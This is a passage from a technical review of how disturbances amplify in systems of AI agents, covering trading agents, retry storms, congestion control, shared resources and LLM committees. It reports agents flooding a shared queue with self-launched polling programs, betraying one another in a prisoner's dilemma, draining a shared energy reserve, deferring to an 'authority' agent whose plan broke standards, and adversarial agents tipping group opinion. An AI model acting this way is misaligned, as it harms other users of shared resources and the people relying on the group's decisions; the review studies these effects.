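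Wang and Saxena's value traders also guarantee a recovery, because they always know the true value, never run out of money and never leave. In 2010, many buyers withdrew when they were needed, so a real crash could be deeper or longer than the simulated one. It could also be milder, since low prices may attract more buyers than the rule allows.

Assumptions about traders' behaviour matter as much as the price rule. Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated Bitcoin market 500 times in *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation*. The market crashed in 17.6% of runs when a language model had proposed the traders' habits from data on past crashes, compared with 0.8% when the researchers drew the habits at random from broad ranges.

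Wang and Saxena measured their agents' behavior instead of assuming it, which is an advantage only for the situations they tested. They never showed a model a price that had fallen more than 6% in five minutes or a holding that was down more than 3%. Both declines are much larger in the 2010-sized crash, so the simulation has to extrapolate. A live check in which Luna made each agent's decisions gave the same crash rates as the measured behavior. However, it covered only the headline result, not the most striking results without an attacker, which come from DeepSeek.

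The comparisons are more reliable than the exact numbers. Halving or doubling the number of value traders changed the 2010-sized fall without agents to 18.4% or 4.6%, but 400 DeepSeek agents still multiplied it by 1.7 or 1.9, about as much as before. In all 15 variations of the market and the agents that Wang and Saxena tried, the order freeze and loss limit together kept the fall within about one percentage point of the fall without agents. These results are good evidence for putting limits outside the model, but much weaker evidence that 300 agents is a dangerous number for any real share.

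Their baseline is also a market with no agents, but the realistic alternative to an AI trader is often a person with the same 300 shares. People sold on false news and used stop-loss orders long before language models existed. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of the company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. To find out whether agents make such a crash worse than people do, researchers would have to put both through the same shock with the same holdings.

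## Agents overloading a shared queue or network

Agents that share a queue or a network affect one another by taking up its capacity, rather than through a price as trading agents do. In an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

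Programmers call this repeated asking *polling*, and it benefits the individual agent. Suppose ten agents each ask once a second, and each free place goes to whichever agent asks next, so each gets a tenth of the places. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. Once the other nine do the same, every agent is back to a tenth, and the system must handle 300 requests a second instead of 10.

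### Copies that ask at the same moment

Requests do more harm when they arrive at the same time, and copies of one model are likely to send them at the same time. Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and the text they have received. When these match, the agents act alike even if they have many options. The 18 of 30 agents that chose the same branch name had all started at the same time. In a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject.

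Just as agents may pick the same obvious name, they may pick the same obvious time to send requests. Suppose 1,000 agents each check a queue once a minute, and the queue can handle 50 requests a second. If they check at random moments, about 17 requests arrive each second, and rarely more than 30. If they all check on the minute, 1,000 requests arrive at once, the last agent waits 20 seconds, and the queue is idle for the remaining 40.

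Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and will not all run on its models. But a shared event can still make them do the same thing at once, as the false headline did with the trading agents. When a service fails, every agent using it notices within seconds, and most will try again.

### An overload that outlasts its cause

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900. A program that gets no answer within one second sends its request again, up to three times. This rule is sensible because messages sometimes get lost. Suppose the server then stops for two seconds.

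| Second | Requests arriving | Requests handled | Requests waiting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (server down) | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 2 (server down) | 1,800 | 0 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,000 | 4,400 |
| 4 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| 5 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 9,600 |

From the third second the server works at full speed again, but all its answers come too late. It takes requests in order of arrival, and each one has already waited nearly two seconds or longer, while the program that sent it stops waiting after one second and tries again. Every request therefore goes out four times. As long as users keep sending 900 new requests a second, the server receives 3,600 a second and the queue grows by 2,600 a second.

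Emptying the queue helps only briefly, because retries keep arriving and within about 0.4 seconds the queue again holds more than a second's work. To stop the growth by turning users away, the operator has to accept fewer than 250 new requests a second, because four times 250 is 1,000. That means refusing nearly three-quarters of new requests. At any rate between 250 and 1,000 new requests a second, this server runs well under normal conditions but may never recover from a brief disruption.

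The retries alone would not keep the overload going. If the server could discard every request whose sender had stopped waiting, without using any capacity to do so, it would answer 1,000 live requests a second. This exceeds the 900 new ones, so the backlog would clear.

A *metastable failure* is a breakdown that sustains itself after its cause has gone. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to parts that would each return to normal on their own but keep disrupting one another. They simulated a server that could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, with a program that retried every four steps. One surge in demand caused only a brief disruption, but another left a backlog that kept growing after demand had returned to normal.

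Lengthening the wait after each retry, or having the server handle new requests before retries, removed the failure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer the server-side change because it adds no waiting, and they consider it better than turning users away, the usual emergency measure. They also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling, so not every metastable failure looks like an overload.

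### How often this happens

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, drawn from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. The longest lasted over three days, and engineers had to cut the load to end most of them. At Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, metastable failures caused at least four of the 15 major outages in a decade.

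These figures are weak evidence of how common the problem is among all failures, because companies mainly publish reports on serious outages, and Huang and colleagues had to use their judgement where a report lacked detail. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), written by employees of a large cloud company, calls metastable failures rare and stresses that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures.

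Operators also accept some of the risk on purpose so that they can serve more requests with the same database. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, can handle 90% of requests and let the same database support 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database, which is ten times what it can answer.

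In a more recent case, the overload outlasted the fault that caused it by about three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers finished repairing a fault that had cut many systems off from a central database at 2:25 a.m. on 20 October 2025. By then, a program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them and had to re-establish it. There were so many servers that attempts timed out before the program could finish them, and each timed-out attempt went back into the queue. Engineers ended this "congestive collapse" by limiting new work and restarting machines, and the program recovered at 5:28 a.m.

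### A rule that each sender follows alone

The early internet had the same problem. Data travels in small *packets*, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. A sender that receives no acknowledgment for a while sends the packet again. Where a fast line meets a slow one, a router stores waiting packets and discards any that do not fit. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

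*Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson and Karels, 1988) traced much of the congestion to the senders. Their standard retransmission timer could adapt only to network loads of up to about 30%. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were delayed but not lost, which added duplicates to an already congested network.

They improved the timer and gave each sender a limit, or *window*, on how many packets it may have in transit at once. A new connection starts with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip, the time it takes for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return. After this phase, which they call slow-start, the window grows by one packet per round trip. The sender treats a missing packet as a sign of congestion and halves the window. It needs no message from the network or information about other senders.

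To test the changes, Jacobson and Karels ran four transfers at once over a link that could carry 25 kilobytes a second, under conditions chosen to cause congestion. With the old software, about 4,000 of 11,000 packets were repeats. One transfer got 8 kilobytes a second, another got 0.5, and a quarter of the link's capacity went to waste. With the new software, 89 of 8,281 packets were repeats and the transfers used the whole link.

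ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* describes this solution as still in use, although the internet had only about 10,000 users in 1986. Later designs react to congestion earlier. According to Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet*, Brakmo and Peterson realised that rising delay signals congestion before any packet is lost, and their 1994 design used this signal.

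### Why slow down sharply and speed up gradually

Jacobson and Karels justify the sharp slowdown with a simple model of a queue. Let L be the length of the queue in one interval, N the new traffic, and γ the effect of the traffic left over from the interval before, including the retries it causes. Then

L(now) = N + γ · L(before)

Here γ is an amplification factor from one interval to the next. If γ is above 1, the queue grows exponentially, so senders have to cut back at least as fast. Halving the window at every loss shrinks it exponentially.

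Speeding up needs more care, because a network fills quickly and empties slowly. Suppose ten senders share a path that can hold 100 packets. If each adds one packet to its window per round trip, they overshoot by at most 10 before the first loss signals congestion. If each doubles its window instead, they can overshoot by nearly 100. Jacobson and Karels warn that increasing the window by a fixed percentage makes traffic oscillate wildly.

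Adding and halving together also even out the senders' shares. In the next table, two senders share a path that can hold 100 packets, and each loses a packet whenever their total reaches 100.

| Moment | Sender A | Sender B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80 | 10 | 70 |
| First loss, after 5 round trips | 85 | 15 | 70 |
| Both halve | 42.5 | 7.5 | 35 |
| Second loss, 25 round trips later | 67.5 | 32.5 | 35 |
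| Both halve | 33.75 | 16.25 | 17.5 |
| Third loss, 25 round trips later | 58.75 | 41.25 | 17.5 |
| Both halve | 29.4 | 20.6 | 8.75 |

Adding the same amount to both windows leaves the difference between them unchanged, and halving both windows halves it. If both windows grew by 10% instead, A would always keep eight times B's share. In practice, shares are less equal. In the test with four transfers, two got 8 kilobytes a second and two got 4.5, because their receivers ran different versions of the software.

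Keeping the system stable leaves some capacity unused. After the first loss, the two senders' total moves between 50 and 100 packets, filling three-quarters of the path on average, although packets stored in the router can keep the link busy during the dips. The total swings this much because both senders halve their number of packets at the same time.

### What random waiting adds

Jacobson and Karels also changed how long a sender waits before resending the same packet. The wait doubles after every failure, a rule known as *exponential backoff*. They argue that a wait that grows more slowly doesn't work in general when a sender doesn't know how many others are competing with it.

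But doubling the wait after each failure does not separate agents that failed at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 agents lose contact with a server that can accept 100 requests a second and rejects the rest. If they all wait exactly 1 second, then 2, then 4, they retry together every time, and the server accepts only 100 of them each time. The last 100 get through on the tenth attempt, after 1,023 seconds (about 17 minutes), and the server is idle for nearly all of that time.

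Agents can instead wait a random time, up to 1 second in the first round and up to 2, 4 and 8 seconds in the next three. The first round again serves about 100 agents. The second spreads 900 requests over two seconds and serves about 200, and the third spreads 700 over four seconds and serves about 400. The remaining 300 agents arrive at fewer than 40 a second in the fourth round, and all get through. This takes about 15 seconds if the rounds stay separate, and somewhat longer if they overlap.

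Large companies still sometimes leave out random, growing waits. According to Google's report on its June 2025 cloud outage, reposted by its customer Ventrata, programs restarted without these waits and created a "herd effect" that overloaded the database they depended on. Recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Ordinary software should choose how long each language-model agent waits, because copies of one model might well give the same number when asked for a random number of seconds.

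### Why would an agent slow down?

A sender that ignores losses gains bandwidth when others slow down in response to them. If A halves its window at each loss and B only ever increases its own, B ends up with nearly all of the path's capacity. If both ignore losses, the result is congestion collapse, as on the Internet in 1986.

Slow-start, part of the 1988 package, needed no enforcement because it helped whoever adopted it. In another of Jacobson and Karels's tests, a single connection without slow-start used only 35% of the capacity available to it and sent almost everything at least twice. With slow-start, it moved more than twice as much data in the first ten seconds. Halving the window benefits other senders, so users had less reason to choose it themselves. It helped that Jacobson and Karels built the rule into the Berkeley Unix operating system, so its users got it without having to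 choose it. They also wanted routers to discard most of the packets from any sender that took more than its share, but in 1988 this was still a plan.

Defaults protect less well against agents that write their own programs, as the polling agents did. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. An experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma gives reason to doubt that it would work. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. Anthropic's agents could talk to one another, yet they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

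Removing the incentive to send repeated requests is safer. If a queue gives each agent a numbered place and ignores its further requests, an agent gains nothing by asking 30 times a second. The operator then has to know which agents belong to which user, since a user could otherwise start 30 agents to get 30 places.

### A reserve that does not refill

A queue recovers once demand falls far enough, but some shared resources do not. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, four copies of one model each managed the electricity of a household with its own battery. At night they could also draw on a shared reserve. The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and refilled each day by

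r · S · (1 − S/60)

where S is the energy left in it and r the speed of renewal, leaving aside wear and the households' own contributions. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, and it stops when the reserve is empty. After using their own supplies, the four households together needed 11 kWh a night.

When the reserve could replace 11 kWh a day or more, the agents kept it at a healthy level almost all the time. In the scarcest setting it could replace at most 9.2 kWh a day, and they emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. Renewal slows as the reserve shrinks, dropping to 8.1 kWh when 20 kWh are left and to 5.1 when 10 are left. At these renewal rates, households that drew their full 11 kWh every night would empty the reserve in the tenth round, while the agents took until round 14 to 20 on average.

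The agents could have avoided draining the reserve, since the gap at the start was 1.8 kWh a night, less than half a kWh per household, or about 5% of what each used. Selfishness does not fully explain the outcome. In the paper's calculations, purely selfish households preserved the reserve if they valued the next round at 95% of the present one, but drained it much as the agents did if they valued it at 90%.

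More reasoning helped Gemini, whose average shortfall below the half-full level fell from 46% to 10%, but not GPT or Grok. The agents could not communicate or see one another's withdrawals, although their instructions warned that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone. The study did not test a remedy, so it is unknown whether a rule like Jacobson's, which would cut withdrawals sharply whenever the reserve fell below half, would have saved the reserve.

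### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person at a remote centre to confirm it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a "concentrated spike" in these requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

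Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Some lights had failed by noon, but no notable trouble occurred until about 5 p.m., when requests were far higher than usual. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

An overload threshold would explain the calm hours. Waymo has not published the real rates, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the remote staff could answer 80 requests a minute. If each of the 829 cars asked for help once every 15 minutes, the staff would receive about 55 requests a minute, and no car would wait long. If each car asked every 8 minutes, they would receive about 104, and within five minutes about 120 cars would be waiting at junctions.

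Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 p.m. San Francisco's transport authority, the SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

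Waymo's account is evidence of a sudden surge in shared demand, but not of a self-sustaining overload like the retry storm. The stopped cars added to the congestion, which may have caused further stops, but Waymo gives no evidence that this sustained the backlog. Random waiting would not have helped, since a car that waits at a junction blocks it. Waymo instead reduced the number of requests. It can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars needn't ask for help at dark traffic lights, as a company director explained at a city hearing covered in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). The SFCTA reports that Waymo declined at the same hearing to say how many remote staff it has for each car, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge the staff could handle.

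## Language-model agents that read one another's answers

Many language-model agents work in groups whose members read one another's answers. Five agents may debate a policy question, or one agent may write a program while others review it. Unlike a line of cars, such a group has no front or back. One agent's mistake can reach all the others and return to that agent by several routes at once, so multiplying amplification factors along a line does not give the total effect.

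### The small-gain condition

Suppose n agents answer a question in rounds, and each reads all the answers from the round before. Let xᵢ be the deviation of agent i, meaning the distance between its answer and the one it would have given without any disturbance. Let gᵢⱼ be the share of agent j's deviation that agent i takes over. Then

xᵢ(next round) = gᵢ₁ · x₁ + gᵢ₂ · x₂ + … + gᵢₙ · xₙ + wᵢ

where wᵢ is any new disturbance to agent i. The numbers gᵢⱼ are amplification factors, and they form a table with a row for each reader and a column for each agent it reads. The table's *largest eigenvalue* is the factor by which the deviations grow per round in the long run. If it is below 1, disturbances stay bounded. Engineers call this the *small-gain condition*.

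If six agents each adopt 0.3 of every peer's deviation and all six are off by 1, each will be off by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in the next round. The largest eigenvalue is therefore 1.5 and the guarantee fails, even though each link passes on less than the full deviation. If the agents adopt only 0.15, the largest eigenvalue is 0.75. The table shows what happens after one agent makes a single mistake of size 1.

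| Rounds later | Total deviation at 0.3 | Total deviation at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06 |

A disturbance can also recur in every round, as when a misleading sentence stays in the agents' instructions. In the steadier group, its effects add up to at most four times its effect in the first round, since 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + … = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4.

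Adding agents can break the guarantee. With a weight of 0.15 per link, a seventh agent raises the eigenvalue to 0.9 and an eighth raises it to 1.05. This assumes that the weight an agent gives each peer doesn't depend on the number of peers. If each agent instead divides a fixed total weight among its peers, the eigenvalue stays the same as the group grows.

The condition also holds for many systems whose response is not proportional to their input. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, proved a generalised version for networks whose members are each stable alone, meaning that a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation. *A Lyapunov-based small-gain theorem for infinite networks* (2019) extends the result to networks with infinitely many members.

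A group that fails the condition may still be stable, because the condition depends only on the size of each influence, not its direction. If agents move towards some peers and away from others, deviations can cancel. With six agents, influences of 0.3 and −0.3 can be arranged in a balanced pattern so that deviations shrink to 0.3 × √5, or about 0.67, of their size each round.

Disturbances can grow even when a system passes the condition. In a one-way chain, no agent's output returns to it, so the largest eigenvalue is zero whatever the agents do. A disturbance can still grow from agent to agent before it leaves the chain, so a designer has to check string stability separately.

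### Committees that drift apart

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, March 2026) tested whether discussion makes small differences grow. Committees of five agents discussed 12 policy questions for 20 rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote an argument and stated how strongly it favoured each of three options.

For the main test, the researchers ran a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a setup where the same input always produced the same discussion. They wrote 20 versions of each question, which differed in wording or formatting but not in facts or options. On almost all the questions, the committees' average preferences moved further apart from round to round, and different versions often led to different recommendations. Wording usually mattered less when the agents judged the question once, without discussion.

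This is good evidence that discussion can enlarge small differences, but it does not prove that the largest eigenvalue was above 1. The agents reread the question in every round, so a change in wording disturbs them each time. In the six-agent group with an eigenvalue of 0.75, the effect of such a repeated disturbance still grows by about 70% between rounds 3 and 20. A committee could therefore satisfy the small-gain condition and still drift far enough to change a close decision.

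The researchers also ran commercial models repeatedly on identical text. They set the temperature to zero, which minimizes the randomness in a model's choice of words. The runs still differed, although many users expect this setting to make a model repeat itself almost exactly. The table shows how the distance between runs grew for one health question.

| Committee | Growth per round | Growth from round 3 to round 20 |
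|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 2.2% | 1.5-fold |
| One model, a role for each agent | 5.6% | 2.5-fold |
| Five models, a role for each agent | 5.3% | 2.4-fold |
| Five models, no roles | 9.9% | 5-fold |

These figures are harder to interpret because commercial models add new variation in every round. If small independent differences only accumulated, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of rounds, and the researchers' method would give a growth rate of about 5% a round. Only the committee of five models without roles clearly exceeds that rate. Shimao and colleagues accept that the commercial runs are weaker evidence of amplification, but getting a different recommendation each time is a problem for users whatever the cause.

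### Copying the most popular choice

In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let people download unfamiliar songs in several separate copies of an online market. In some copies, people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and songs that gained an early lead by chance became hits. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models and 168,480 agents.

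Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. Each agent in turn chose four of 48 song titles, read the lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw nothing about other agents' choices. Eight populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the titles in random order. Another eight also saw these counts, but with the songs ranked by them.

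Random halves of a population recommended nearly the same songs when the counts were hidden, but populations running on the same model produced different hits when the counts were visible. The first 30 agents' choices predicted the songs' later popularity better than their popularity with hidden counts did. This was true of 12 of the 13 models when titles were in random order and of all 13 when the list was ranked.

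A simple model shows why early luck can last. Suppose two songs start with one recommendation each, and every new agent recommends one of them with a probability equal to its share of the recommendations so far. The shares settle, but each song's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. On average, each new recommendation preserves the imbalance, so the amplification factor is 1 and early luck does not fade. Stronger copying pushes one song's share towards 100%, whereas independent taste pulls the shares back towards the agents' own preferences.

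The agents copied more than people had. With titles in random order, visible counts moved the agents' recommendations about nine times as far from their independent choices as they had moved people's, on a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. With ranked lists, the shift was four times as large as people's. In 15 of the 16 human populations, downloads were closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment than in the first. With ranked lists, the agents' choices showed almost no such correction on average.

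Reasoning models copied less. Other models moved 2.4 times as far from their independent choices as reasoning models did when lists were in random order, and 3.2 times as far when lists were ranked. With ranked lists, GPT-5 moved about as far as people did, and GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people. More capable models may therefore be less prone to this kind of copying, although they did not reliably correct it once it had started.

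The comparison with people is only rough, because people listened to music and downloaded it, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Hashemi and colleagues say that a matched test on people is still needed. An agent that has to pick four songs from 48 unfamiliar titles has little information besides the counts, so following them is reasonable. But the counts mostly record the choices of earlier agents that followed the counts for the same reason.

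### When a group overrules its members

A group can also settle on an opinion that most of its members would reject if they were undecided. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of 50 agents, all on the same model. At each step, one agent saw the opinions of all the others and chose between two options. The researchers tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In almost every case, the probability of choosing the first opinion followed the same S-shaped curve:

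P = ½ · (1 + tanh[β · (m + h)])

Here m is the group's average opinion, from −1 if everyone holds the second opinion to +1 if everyone holds the first. The number h measures the model's own bias, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. If an unbiased group is evenly split, a small shift in m changes the average response by β times as much. So β corresponds to the largest eigenvalue, and the group tips towards one side if β is above 1.

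Near agreement, the curve flattens and the same agents damp disturbances. Suppose β is 2 and the bias h is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split chooses the first opinion 69% of the time. But a group in which 94% already hold the second opinion tends to stay that way, because its agents respond to a small departure from this state with one only about half as large. By the same formula, such a group could not stay on the side its members disfavour if the bias exceeded about 0.27.

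With Google's Gemma 3 27B, groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, but not on the others. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels, for example, always ended up favouring renewable energy. When the researchers started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, the formula correctly distinguished the pairs on which groups stayed there from those on which they recovered.

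A temporary disturbance can permanently change such a group's opinion. In one run, 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined 50 ordinary agents, and the group switched opinion and did not switch back after the 35 left. Thirty-five is not a small number next to 50, although according to the abstract small numbers of adversarial agents can tip a group. De Marzo and colleagues found that the number needed depends on β and h, so other groups may be easier to tip.

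Group size can also change the outcome, as Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Agents met in random pairs, and each chose one of two words. Both gained 100 points if their words matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups of up to many thousands of agents.

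Across 11 pairs of words, interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed the agents' initial preference, and sometimes created one where single agents had none. For one pair, a single GPT-4o agent had no initial preference, but larger groups settled on the same word more often than smaller ones.

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on the favoured word |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
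| 1,000 | 100% |

A few chance matches can decide which word a small group settles on, but in a large group these chance effects average out and a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories determines the word. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For one pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more favoured the other, so a trial with five agents would have wrongly predicted which word larger groups favour.

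Flint and colleagues also calculated the largest eigenvalue near each possible agreement. Both agreements were often stable, so the eigenvalues could not show which one a group would reach. The experiment involved only a choice of words, and the researchers do not claim that the favoured word was harmful, but a trial of a small group is still weak evidence about how a large one will behave.

### Errors in teams of agents

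Agents that divide up a task can pass factual errors to one another, as well as preferences. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular software packages for building such teams in *From Spark to Fire*. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents later relied on it. In five of the six packages, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

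Their model of this spread has two main numbers. In each round, an agent that has accepted the error drops it with probability δ, and an agent that has not accepted it takes it over from each affected agent it reads with probability β (unrelated to the β in the opinion curve). If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing who reads whom, an error that is still rare grows when

β · ρ > δ

When the researchers fitted the model to their teams, they found that the agents spread the error quickly and almost never dropped it. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025 a round. For teams where every agent could read all the others, β was 0.37 and δ was 0.025. With these values, even two agents that read each other would satisfy the condition for growth, because their ρ is 1.

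The criterion is misleading for a strict one-way chain, where ρ is zero. It predicts no growth, but an error can still reach every agent in turn, as it largely did in the chains that Xie and colleagues tested. Their experiment was also a harsh test, because the error was in an agent's own instructions, which agents have good reason to trust. An obvious mistake in another agent's message might not have spread as far.

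In teams where a coordinator exchanges messages with several workers, an error that started with the coordinator reached the whole team. An error that started with a worker reached only 10% of the team in one package and 16% in the other.

A coordinator can also stop errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Teams whose members worked separately, with no one checking their results before combining them, amplified errors by a factor of 17.2. Teams with a central coordinator that checked the work amplified them by a factor of 4.4. The agents working separately did not read one another's work, so feedback between them can't explain the factor of 17.2. That factor measures the harm from missing checks and is not comparable with the amplification factor of a single link.

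The small-gain condition explains how a coordinator can be both a safeguard and a weak point. If it takes over a share a of each of n workers' deviations, and each worker takes over a share b of the coordinator's, the largest eigenvalue is

√(n · a · b)

With five workers and both shares at 0.6, the eigenvalue is about 1.34. If the coordinator catches three-quarters of the workers' errors, a falls to 0.15 and the eigenvalue to 0.67. But this doesn't reduce the coordinator's own errors, which still reach all five workers, so someone has to check its work too.

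Even with better checking, a team can do worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues found that on planning tasks whose steps depend on one another, every team design they tested did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent. On financial analysis that could be split into parts, centrally coordinated teams did 81% better than a single agent.

### Where the theory fits badly

Some researchers now apply the eigenvalue condition to language-model agents. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses it to predict whether false claims die out or spread, and *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) proves that small errors can grow without limit when an eigenvalue is larger than 1. But the condition's usefulness depends on the numbers in the table. *Contagion Networks* (2026), for example, defines every agent's influence on itself as 1. The largest eigenvalue therefore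 cannot be less than 1, so comparing it with 1 cannot identify a group that damps disturbances.

Amplification factors are hard to measure for language models because their answers change in jumps. If an agent has to recommend one of three options, most small changes in what it reads have no effect, but a small change near a tipping point can switch its recommendation. Its amplification factor is therefore usually zero and occasionally very large. Averaging over many agents or many runs smooths out the jumps, which is why De Marzo's curve fits so well. This smoothing isn't available for a committee of five that meets once.

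The agents also add new errors, which the eigenvalue does not account for. In *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026), agents updated a number and two other values over 12 steps. In the chain, one agent carried out each step. In the star, four agents made proposals and a judge combined them. In the mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted.

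| Layout | Eigenvalue measure | Total error over 12 steps | Change in result after an outside disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 2,094 | 238 |
| Star | 10 | 1,184 | 444 |
| Mesh | 10 | 1,241 | 247 |

The chain made the largest errors, although its eigenvalue suggested it would be the steadiest. Parks and Alharthi explain that the chain passes on each agent's small errors uncorrected, while the star and the mesh average them out. Averaging four independent answers halves the typical random error, so the chain's errors should be twice as large as the others'. They were 1.7 to 1.8 times as large. When the researchers changed the number from outside, the star's final result moved almost twice as much as the others'. The best layout may therefore depend on where the disturbance comes from, although a test of one small model and three layouts is too limited to establish a general rule.

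Agents can also change whom they listen to during a discussion. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents who learned one of them was an authority followed it even when its plan broke the required standards. After repeated rounds, majorities also prevailed when the moderator had initially opposed them.

Such changes can defeat the small-gain test. Suppose a team has three planners and three reviewers. In odd rounds, each planner takes on 0.6 of every reviewer's deviation and the reviewers ignore everyone. In even rounds, the roles reverse. The largest eigenvalue in any one round is zero, because influence runs only one way. Averaged over time, each link is 0.3 and the largest eigenvalue is 0.9, which still passes. Yet a deviation of 1 in every reviewer becomes 1.8 in every planner after one round and 3.24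 in every reviewer after two, so a tester who measured only average influence would approve a team whose deviations more than triple every two rounds.

### What engineers can guarantee

Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, surveyed language models that help control physical systems such as robots and power grids. They recommend that the model set goals or limits every few seconds or minutes and leave fast decisions to a conventional controller with proven stability. If the model's errors are limited in size and the controller tolerates disturbances of that size, the whole system stays within bounds.

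The weak point of Du and Chan's argument is that it relies on a limit on the model's errors. A language model can be confidently wrong, and no general method exists for calculating how wrong it could be. Du and Chan therefore call their argument a design template, not a theorem, and describe finding such a limit as the most important open problem in the field. One partial solution is to estimate the model's uncertainty statistically and have it hand over the decision when the uncertainty is too high.

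For groups of agents, the survey found heavy use of language models but almost no proofs of stability. The only designs with a real safety guarantee put a separate program between the model and the machines. In one drone display, for instance, a language model proposes the drones' positions and another program corrects them to prevent collisions. This guarantees that the drones stay apart, but not that the display makes sense. A similar check seems hard to build for a policy committee, because no formula separates safe recommendations from unsafe ones.

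### Which changes damped the growth

Hiding the popularity counts was the most effective change in the music experiment because it removed the feedback altogether. If agents need to see the counts, showing the songs in random order is safer than ranking them. Ranking moved choices further from independent taste for 12 of the 13 models, and it made the hits less predictable for 12 of the 13. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four also reduced copying, probably because popularity then had less influence on which songs they considered. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 did not help the models without reasoning, so their copying was not simply caused by random word choice.

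In the policy committees, each agent normally saw the last 15 arguments, about three rounds' worth for five agents. When the researchers cut this to the last three, runs moved apart more slowly on all four questions tested. Cutting it to one also slowed the divergence on both questions where they tried it. This fits the small-gain account, because an old argument that stays in view keeps influencing new ones.

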